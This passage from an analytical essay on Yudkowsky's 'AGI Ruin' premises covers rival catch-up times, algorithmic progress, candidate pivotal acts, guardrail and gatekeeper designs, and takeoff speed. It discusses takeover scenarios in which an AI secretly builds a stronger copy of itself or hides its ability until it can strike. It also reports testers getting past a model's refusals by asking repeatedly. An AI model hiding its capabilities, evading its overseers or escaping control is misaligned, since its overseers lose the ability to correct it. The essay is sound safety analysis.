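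Kulveit answered that Bensinger had conflated two claims: that no smooth path to a good future exists, which Kulveit found highly implausible, and that such paths exist but humanity will not take one without deliberate effort, which he found plausible. He expected commercial pressure to help, since developers may find that aligned systems perform better, but he did not claim it would be enough. He also attributed the disagreement to different estimates of how likely disaster is by default. People nearly certain of doom will favor bold acts with uncertain results because they have little to lose, while somewhat more hopeful people have more reason to avoid them.

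## How soon rivals catch up

Whether anyone needs a pivotal act depends first on premise 1, that several actors will become able to build a lethal AI. Yudkowsky guesses that five more actors will be able to within two years of the first. Nobody can check this directly because, as far as anyone knows, no developer has reached that point. But researchers can measure lead time for the weaker systems that already exist. Lead time is how long a developer holds a capability before rivals have it.

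Rivals seem to catch up in less than two years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Within nine months, by late April 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba had all released models with higher scores, although Alibaba's margin was a fraction of a point, well within the index's uncertainty. Moonshot also published its model's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

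### Measured gaps

Models like Moonshot's are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Closed models stay on the developer's computers, and customers use them over the internet. The gap between the best open and closed models is a useful measure of lead time because it shows roughly when developers lose control of a capability.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading model by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. They recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That test is lenient, and under a stricter one that requires the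 open model to have the higher score, the gap grows to six months. On an average day the leading model was eight points ahead, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Even the stricter figure may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and estimates that relying on public benchmarks causes an error of almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so an index of released models misses them.

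*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how far open models trail closed ones at one dangerous skill, breaking into computers. The leading open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best closed models from February. On a simulated corporate network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. These results put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early and mid 2025. The institute regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they contain no active defenders.

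It is not clear that the gap is closing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a gap that had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, but Epoch AI's estimate of four months is slightly higher than its estimate of three months for 2023 to October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference from UK AISI's July figure need not mean that the leaders have pulled away.

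The gaps among the leading American companies are about as short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that these companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks was a real sacrifice, according to the passage copied in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Short leads suited his argument, but they also agree with what outsiders have measured. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether Chinese companies would push the frontier much further after catching up.

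### How rivals catch up

Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, although they have far less compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much compute as Chinese companies, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculated from past trends in compute and capabilities that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about seven.

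IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. A company that could never afford to discover how to solve hard problems can collect millions of worked solutions from a model that can already solve them. IFP estimates that this recovers about six and a half of the 13 months, though it had little evidence to calibrate the figure. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges with Claude that it attributed to Chinese companies collecting training data. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, which mainly had the model write and run software.

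The leading companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk collection of outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that safeguards cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk questions whether hiding the reasoning protects programming skill in particular. A customer still sees which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and the tests show whether the code works. A follower can therefore train on the visible actions and use its own reinforcement learning for the rest.

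The other ways of catching up need no contact with the leader's model:

- Published methods save a follower the cost of failed experiments. Even when a company publishes nothing, its success tells everyone that a thing is possible, and researchers talk to one another.
- Leaders pay high prices for new collections of training tasks, and suppliers often sell them far more cheaply and widely a few months later.
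- Stealing a model's parameters closes the gap at once. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make this harder.
- Followers can buy, rent or smuggle more chips, as far as the supply allows.

ChinaTalk's author compares all this to a cyclist drafting behind a leader who breaks the wind. Without that help, the author estimates, Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, similarly expect that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. If they are right, measured lead times show how fast followers move when somebody else goes first, and are poor evidence that the same followers would reach a new and dangerous level on their own.

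### How fast the cost falls

Premise 1 also relies on better algorithms, so testing it requires knowing how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Estimates of the annual reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold, partly because researchers have measured different things.

The lowest comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a known regularity, called a scaling law, that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N and the amount of text D it trains on:

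error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains at any scale, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so the formula treats a 2023 model as larger, and trained on more text, than a 2018 model with the same actual size and training data. They used the growth rates that best fit past models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining and leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, distillation and other later steps.

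In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, using its own capability index instead of prediction error to measure capability. Its method treats a model's score as k × log(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and its yearly rise is the progress. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differ in compute but share a training recipe, and they had only twelve, from three generations of Meta's Llama series. Small errors in k change the result considerably. As a check, they compared models of equal capability directly, a method they considered less reliable. This gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

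MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by an analyst on its governance team, relies mainly on directly comparing the training compute that models needed to reach the same score on a public index. For each of a series of scores, the analyst listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through those models over time. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in compute. The median fall was sixteenfold, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

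The estimated rate of algorithmic progress ranges from about twofold a year at one score level to about thirty-thousandfold at another. The highest estimate starts from xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* acknowledges that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. A reader argued that Grok 3 and one Llama model were driving the whole result, but withdrew the claim after the analyst removed both and still found a median of sixteenfold and an average of 44-fold. The reader's other objections stood: developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and newer models use more compute while answering, which the analysis does not count.

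The analyst and the reader ended up closer than their argument suggests. For the year to September 2026, the analyst predicted about a twentyfold fall and the reader about a thirteenfold one, though the reader thought such figures overstate real progress. The analyst's overall estimate was also twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different rates. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better methods raise what a given amount of compute can do. MIRI's analyst measured how quickly followers catch up when they can use everything the leaders have already made, including the leaders' models. Catch-up is the relevant rate for rivals, but it is less stable because it would fall if leaders kept their models private. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most of the gain may come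 from better data, which followers can sometimes buy.

### The catch-up calculation

If the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of r each year, an actor with a fraction s of the compute the leader used can match the result after ln(1/s) / ln(r) years. If r is 3, the requirement falls to a third after one year, a ninth after two and an eighty-first after four, so an actor with one per cent of the leader's compute can match the result in a little over four years.

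| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Wait with 1% of the leader's compute | Wait with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6× | Epoch AI | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 7 months |

The table assumes that the actor's compute stays fixed. If its compute also tripled every year, the threefold rate would become ninefold, and an actor with one per cent would wait 2.1 years instead of 4.2. The uncertainty about the rate matters just as much. With fixed compute, the same actor would wait anywhere from ten months to more than six years if the rate is between twofold and 200-fold a year, the range MIRI's analyst thinks likely.

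The American lead over China, measured at about seven months, offers a rough check on these rates. With a sixteenth of the compute, a follower would need two and a half years to catch up at the threefold rate and about eight months at the sixtyfold rate. Growth in the followers' own compute must be part of why the gap is so short, so the comparison cannot settle the rate, but threefold alone looks too slow to explain it.

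On these figures, Yudkowsky's two-year estimate is a reasonable guess for an actor with one per cent of the leader's compute, but too long for a major company. The calculation does not cover how many actors have that much compute, or whether governments will let them use it.

### Whether leaders meet the dangers first

Cheaper training helps leaders as well as followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, where more actors can reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, where every actor can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. If costs fall tenfold, a small laboratory can build last year's best model, and the largest one can train a model with ten times the effective compute. The actors with the most compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first,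 including dangerous ones. If they test for danger and report what they find, everyone else gets some warning before those capabilities spread.

UK AISI treats the gap in cyber skills between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. A bank or hospital can use the best closed models to find and fix its weaknesses before attackers have an open model of the same quality. Once attackers have one, its developers can no longer withdraw it or block misuse. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

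How useful the warning is depends on whether the dangerous level of ability stays the same. A follower's model that matched the best hacking tools of early 2026 would be much less dangerous if people had spent the intervening months fixing their software. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that some abilities have no such defense. If an AI can design self-replicating machines that kill everyone, it matters little that the leader has a better model, and every follower who reaches that level is a new threat.

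Followers may also take longer to reach the dangerous level than their past record suggests. In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its measured gap between open and closed models does not predict whether open models will repeat them. The institute and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which set a new record for open models but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not manage the hardest exploits, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. An average gap of a few months can hide a much longer one in the skill that matters, and the gap could lengthen or shrink once AI systems do most of the research.

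The leader's head start is less reassuring when the danger is takeover by a misaligned AI, because the leader is then the first to run the lethal system. There is a warning period only if the leader survives finding out that the system is dangerous, or if its tests reveal the danger in time. Even then, a lead of months may be too short to use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

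## Whether a weak AI could carry out a pivotal act

A careful developer whose rivals are months behind has that long to do something about them. According to premise 4, nothing it could do with a harmless AI would be enough. A counterexample would have to meet three conditions, which come from point 7 of "AGI Ruin":

- The AI is passively safe, so it could do no great harm whatever its goals were.
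- The act stops every rival, including a state laboratory abroad and an open-source group that appears a year later.
- People could not already do it without the AI.

The third condition is easy to overlook. If people could stop every rival today, for example by treaty, that would count against premise 5, and the AI would add nothing.

An AI can sometimes meet both the first and third conditions, although Yudkowsky thinks they exclude each other. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins solved a problem that biologists had failed to solve for decades, and nobody thinks those programs could overpower anyone. The proof oracle would be another program of this kind. Meeting the second condition as well is harder, so for each candidate it matters what the AI would do to the next developer, and how capable and trusted it would have to be.

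### Mass persuasion

People who discuss pivotal acts have suggested automated media campaigns that would turn the public against rival companies until the law shut them down. Yudkowsky was referring to a weaker version of this when he joked about GPT-4 improving debate on Twitter. AI systems at the time were, on average, no more persuasive than people, but they have since become more persuasive than people.

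*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against several kinds of human persuader. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among volunteers who had chatted about something neutral.

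The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. When 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the same AI, they still lost by about four points. In a separate experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

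The AI won by volume, sending almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and volunteers mostly could not tell which claims were accurate. So an AI can outdo the best people at something important without working out anything they could not have worked out, which Yudkowsky's explanation does not allow for.

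The effect on the next developer is much less clear. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. The participants had been paid and had talked with the AI for a median of 14 minutes, conditions that a campaign would struggle to reproduce. Even a lasting change of opinion would stop rivals only if every country with a capable developer passed and enforced a law to stop them, including countries whose rulers need not listen to voters. Rivals could also use the same persuasive AI.

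A supporter could reply that two percentage points can decide a close vote and that people talk to AI many times. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A campaign might also concentrate on a few hundred officials. But it would still have to win the agreement of people who were free to refuse, as campaigns always have, and people can already campaign without AI.

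An AI so persuasive that nobody could refuse it would not depend on anyone already being willing to agree, but it would not be weak, because it could also persuade the people responsible for checking it.

### A narrow system for one engineering task

Many people who take pivotal acts seriously hope for a narrow superintelligence that is far better than humans at one kind of engineering and poor at everything else. Their usual example is a system that designs molecular machines.

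In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list several ways to make an AI safer by restricting it. Developers can confine its knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, or let it plan only a short way ahead. Most scientific work stays within one field, so a specialised network may be enough for now. For problems that need broader creativity, they suggest training a narrow system on material from a more general one, so that it gains some of the general system's skill but knows only its own subject.

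Yudkowsky's point 8, about red and blue cars, is an objection to this, because he expects the methods that training finds most easily to work on other problems too. The protein programs show that this does not always happen, but their task suited specialisation unusually well, since the questions had a fixed form and there were many known answers to learn from. There are no examples to learn from of machines tracking down the world's GPUs while the GPUs' owners try to stop them. An AI designing such machines would have to foresee what could go wrong in unfamiliar places, and it is hard to see how training could teach that without also teaching a good deal of general reasoning.

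Suppose developers did build a system that designed molecular machines and knew nothing else. Its users would have to work out the rest of the plan themselves, which was supposed to be beyond people. They would have to decide what the machines should do, where to send them and how to answer the chip designers' countermeasures. One sceptic pointed out that with a merely narrow system "you need to work out the details yourself", and that the details are probably horribly complicated.

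They would also need time. An engineer argued that resources and delays limit attempts to stop rivals more than intelligence does. In the engineer's experience, thinking of a solution took less than one per cent of the effort in a hardware project, and the rest went into building it, finding out why it failed and rebuilding it. Ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took a year during the chip shortage. A new kind of factory would also cost billions and attract the attention of competitors and governments. If the leading developer were four to eight months ahead, a rival could catch up before the first machine worked.

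Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently capable AI would learn more from fewer experiments and would have existing firms make its first components. That may be true, but an AI that could do this would be general and resourceful, and he lists these same abilities as lethal. A narrow designer is therefore too slow unless it gains abilities that make it no longer narrow.

The machine's owners would also be a danger. Changing its target from chips to people would be enough to make it a weapon, so even if the AI that designed it were harmless, everyone else would still have to trust the developer.

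### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio has a more ambitious proposal, which relies on removing an AI's goals instead of its knowledge. An AI agent acts to bring something about, whereas the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 would only explain and predict. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and the other would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would consider many theories at once and report how uncertain it was.

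Such a system could help scientists choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for someone else's AI agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the action would break the rule under at least one of them, and block the action if that chance was too high. Its designers would first adapt existing language models to this job, though they admit these are not perfectly reliable. In the long run they want to train a new system from scratch, because a model that learns by imitating human writing may pick up human drives.

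Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out the core of the design, a network that they call the Predictor. Its training data would treat most texts as claims that somebody made, so that "someone wrote X" is a fact and X itself is a hypothesis. Its training would never reward it for what happened after people used its answers. Before releasing an answer, the system would compare the risk of releasing it with the risk of keeping silent, and it would keep silent if

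log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if silent) > α

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is the largest increase in log-odds of harm that the operators will tolerate. If an answer would raise the chance of some harm from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. The system would withhold the answer if α were 2 and release it if α were 3.

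Scientist AI is not weak in the sense that premise 4 requires, and in Yudkowsky's comparison it is closer to the reactor than to the sponge. It might know more than any human scientist, and it is harmless only if its designers succeeded in giving it no goals.

Philosophers raised the main technical worry about such question-answering machines long ago. People act on the answers, so a machine that had somehow acquired a goal could pursue it by choosing what to say. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that their system would favour short theories, because every extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory about a thousand times less likely at the start. However, this holds for an ideal calculation, which a real network only approximates.

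The 2026 paper deals with the network itself. To cause great harm, a Predictor would need to make many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues argue that such networks are very rare among those training could produce, and that nothing in training pushes toward them. From these assumptions they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data. The paper also specifies what sorting texts into claims and facts must achieve, but gives no algorithm for doing it. The argument makes the design worth building and testing, but a proof from assumptions about training cannot show that those assumptions will hold for a superhuman network.

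Scientist AI would hardly affect a developer who ignores it. The rule above counts only the risk that the system's own answer adds. A rival's dangerous AI raises the risk about equally whether the system answers or not, so it barely changes the rule's result. As a guardrail, Scientist AI can restrain only the agents whose owners install it.

Bengio and colleagues have not shown, and do not claim to have shown, that a passively safe system such as their Scientist AI is enough. They write that global coordination is the only way out of the race between developers, and hope that agreement will be easier to reach once people can get many of AI's benefits safely. They warn that somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it the results. They also accept that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against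 a rogue one, because treaties can reduce that danger but cannot remove it. They would use Scientist AI as a trustworthy adviser in automated alignment research, to find out whether such an agent is possible.

*AI Safety* (2026) also gives Scientist AI a partial role. It describes a supervisor that predicts the effects of an agent's actions, such as installing a software patch, and is used alongside independent verification and operational controls.

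### Gatekeepers and mathematical proof

In 2024 David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, began leading a programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) introduced the programme's central idea, a "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in one application, such as balancing an electricity grid or designing clinical trials. ARIA hoped to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to offer the kind of numerical safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power stations and airliners. Dalrymple called this "constructing safety by design" in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis on which the programme was based.

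For a power grid, engineers would first specify mathematically what must never happen, such as an overload on a particular line. They would also need a model that predicts how the grid responds to each action. An AI would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that in this model the chance of an overload stays below a chosen limit. A simple program would check the proof, and the engineers would use only plans that passed.

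Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the plan, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who produced it. Even a very capable system with bad intentions could therefore do useful work. The proof oracle has the same advantage, but its proofs concern only pure mathematics, whereas a gatekeeper's would concern equipment that people depend on.

People would have to trust the model and the written limits instead. A proof gives no protection against a failure that the model leaves out. The method therefore works best on something like a grid, which engineers understand well enough to model closely and where they face no opponent. A pivotal act would require the method to work against many rival developers trying to outwit it, and nobody has a model of the world in which one could prove that they will all fail.

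The plan is a less direct way out of the period of acute risk. Specialised agents behind gatekeepers could deliver much of what people want from AI, which would weaken the case for running general agents without safeguards. They could also help produce software without exploitable faults and better protection against disease, which would leave a later rogue AI fewer ways to cause harm. This is plausible, and a gatekeeper for one application may be safe enough to use. But the plan makes a rival's AI less dangerous without preventing anyone from building it, and it depends on grid operators, hospitals and software companies around the world choosing to take part. A company that found gatekeepers slow or expensive could choose not to use them.

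ARIA has since moved away from specialised systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved so quickly that the money would do more good if spent on a broader set of mathematical tools. ARIA cancelled the planned support for a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow, and in May 2026 it updated its thesis to concentrate on the tools and on cybersecurity. It now wants fleets of ordinary AI agents to produce software and other work that comes with proofs. ARIA says it still believes in the original vision, but a developer hoping to rely on a narrow AI would face the same competition from rapidly improving general models.

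### Systems that are strong in some fields

An AI that interfered with rivals' computers would affect the next developer more directly than any of these candidates. But an AI able to disable all of those computers and keep them disabled could presumably also use them for its own ends, so it would not be passively safe.

All these verdicts depend on people being able to tell a weak AI from a strong one, and the models of 2026 make that harder. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI was already superhuman in some fields and lacking in others, and concluded that there may be no definite "AGI moment", only a steady rise in risk as particular abilities improve. Current models out-argue champion debaters in text, and some of them are very good at breaking into computers. ARIA's revised thesis cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt, on its own, a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools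 that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. These abilities do not give a model the power to take over the world or to stop every rival.

Uneven AI abilities create a difficulty for premise 4, because stopping rivals and overpowering humanity may require different skills. Bensinger ranks pivotal acts as harder than seizing power, which assumes that both lie on one scale. An AI that wanted to rule without people would eventually have to replace the human labour that keeps its computers running, while an AI that helped a government stop rivals could rely on people for electricity, policing and diplomacy. So a system might be useful for stopping rivals, perhaps by finding hidden data centres, and still be unable to survive without people.

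That is a real but narrow gap in Yudkowsky's flat denial that pivotal weak acts exist, because in this example the rivals stop when a state or an alliance compels them, or when their own governments agree, and the AI makes the task easier. Whether that would be enough depends mainly on premise 5. For a single developer facing rivals who do not want to be stopped, none of the candidates meets all three conditions, and the reasons they fail are better evidence for premise 4 than the fact that nobody has named a success.

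Uneven capabilities also make it harder to be sure that a system is passively safe. A model that is very good at hacking or persuasion can do serious damage in the wrong hands long before it could take over or protect anyone. A system found to be safe may also not stay safe. If a model is harmless because it plans badly, it stops being harmless when its next version plans well or somebody connects it to another system that does.

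## Fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

If no weak AI can stop rival developers, a developer who wants to stop them needs a strong AI before they have one. The leading companies are only months apart, which does not seem like enough time to subdue competitors around the world. Researchers who think it could be enough usually expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days to months. They also expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everybody else.

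### How far the argument depends on them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the terms "fast takeoff" and "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a DSA as a level of technology and other resources sufficient for "complete world domination". The definition concerns what an actor could do, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that an actor with the advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try to use it and fail.

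People use the terms for takeoff speed inconsistently. AI Impacts, a research group, lists Bostrom's ranges as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. In the debate over whether aligned AI must be able to stop rival developers, "slow" usually means a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At the recent rate of about 3 per cent, output takes more than twenty years to double.

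The argument that a weak AI is not enough does not depend on a fast takeoff or a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals could become dangerous over ten years as well as over ten days. But both strongly affect what anyone can do about the rivals. One developer could force all the others to stop only if it had something close to a decisive strategic advantage. A company four months ahead is unlikely to get one unless AI improves very quickly in those months. An alliance of most governments would not need such a large lead in AI capability to stop the rivals.

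Premise 5, that people cannot stop the rivals without AI, is also much easier to defend if the dangerous period lasts weeks, because treaties and export controls take years to arrange.

### Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery, yet they have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. He concludes that a small change in design can greatly expand what a mind can do, and that AI developers may stumble on such a change.

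He expects a further jump when AI can improve itself, and compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons in a reactor is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations. If the figure is 1.001, the number of neutrons has grown about 22,000-fold by then, so a tiny change in the reactor's design completely changes its behaviour. An AI could also read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, which people cannot do with their own brains.

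Yudkowsky doubts that economic growth would give much warning of a fast takeoff. He argued in 2021 that researchers could already design some vaccines in a day and that the rest of the time went to approval and other procedures, so an AI that designed them in an hour would change little. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI bypassed human institutions altogether. An AI that was waiting for its chance could change its behaviour just as abruptly.

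These arguments show that a sudden jump is possible, but not how likely it is or how much extra ability an AI would gain before it ran short of chips. In Yudkowsky's detailed scenario, developers give a promising system ten times the computing power and it secretly builds a better version of itself elsewhere. He offered this as one possibility among many.

### Christiano's case for a slow one

Christiano argues that developers will have very powerful AI before they have overwhelmingly powerful AI, because they try to make each system as useful as they can. If spending some sum would produce an AI able to take over the world, then spending half as much six months earlier would probably have produced an extremely valuable one, and somebody would have done it. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so in his view the leap from chimpanzees to humans is a poor guide to AI progress.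 A reader raised the harder case of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about as large as anyone's but who was far better at inventing things. Christiano thought his answer still applied, though less strongly, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical skill.

Christiano extended the case in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which describes AI that improves itself as AI doing research much as people do, and getting gradually better at it. He therefore sees no crucial threshold at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He also doubts that a system could hide great ability while waiting for a chance to strike, because developers constantly train their models to do impressive things, and training would select against any that held back. He argues that before an AI could design molecular machines that overpower humanity, other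 systems would either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human science.

If he is right, alignment research should speed up too. He expects AI to be a great help with alignment by the time it can double the pace of AI research. Vanessa Kosoy objected in her review that this is far from obvious, because success may be much easier to specify in AI research than in alignment research. If AI made capability research ten times faster and alignment research only twice as fast, four months would bring 40 months of progress on capabilities and eight on alignment.

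The two sides disagree less about dates than their labels suggest. Christiano thinks AI will probably take years to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, with a real chance that it takes months, and he agrees that this makes alignment harder. In an older model published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson measured takeoff from AI that can do 20 per cent of the world's mental work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. He predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is smooth but very steep.

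Progress might also be gradual at first and sudden later. Christiano had once modelled AI progress with the equation

dx/dt = x²

where x is the level of ability. Its solution, x = 1/(T − t), rises smoothly and becomes infinite at date T. (Real growth would hit some limit first.) Kosoy suggested that AI designed specifically for improving itself might follow a steeper curve of the same kind, which starts below the old one and overtakes it. Ability does not jump where the curves cross, but its rate of growth does. If the old curve had ten years left to run and the new one is ten times as steep at the crossing, only one year is left.

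This possibility limits what we can learn from recent years. The 2026 reappraisal of "AGI Ruin" favoured Christiano, but if the jump comes only when AI can do research on its own, both sides should expect steady progress until then. Christiano's economic test may even favour the other side. No four-year doubling of world output has begun, so if overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived within the next few years, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

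### What a four-month lead is worth

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff, when many developers would advance together. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and looked at how much of an advantage a technological lead gave in the original. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of three years should be enough at 10 times the speed, and about four months at 100 times.

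Kokotajlo thought a company could hold such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in a slow takeoff at 30 per cent or more.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws the central step of the original argument, in which Kokotajlo had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, the leader pulls further ahead in ideas but not in time. In the same way, when two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also helps its rivals, its lead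 in ideas grows a little while its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

The difference shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose a developer is four months ahead, and its research speeds up m times when it crosses some threshold, such as building AI that can do most of its researchers' work. If its rival keeps to the old pace, the leader makes 4 × m months of ordinary progress before the rival crosses the same threshold:

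- At a twofold speed-up it gains eight months of ordinary progress, roughly the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and of GPT-5.5.
- At a tenfold speed-up it gains 40 months, roughly the time from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the frontier models of spring 2026.

A lead equal to eight months of progress would give a developer a better product, while a forty-month lead might give it a system its rivals could not withstand, at least if later progress is as useful as earlier progress was.

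But rivals can speed up too, by distilling the leader's models, stealing them, or buying access and using them for research. If this doubled the rival's speed, it would cross the threshold after two months instead of four, and a leader working ten times faster would gain 20 months of progress instead of 40. If the whole field sped up tenfold together, the rival would cover its four months of work in about 12 days. The value of the lead therefore depends as much on secrecy as on the size of the speed-up.

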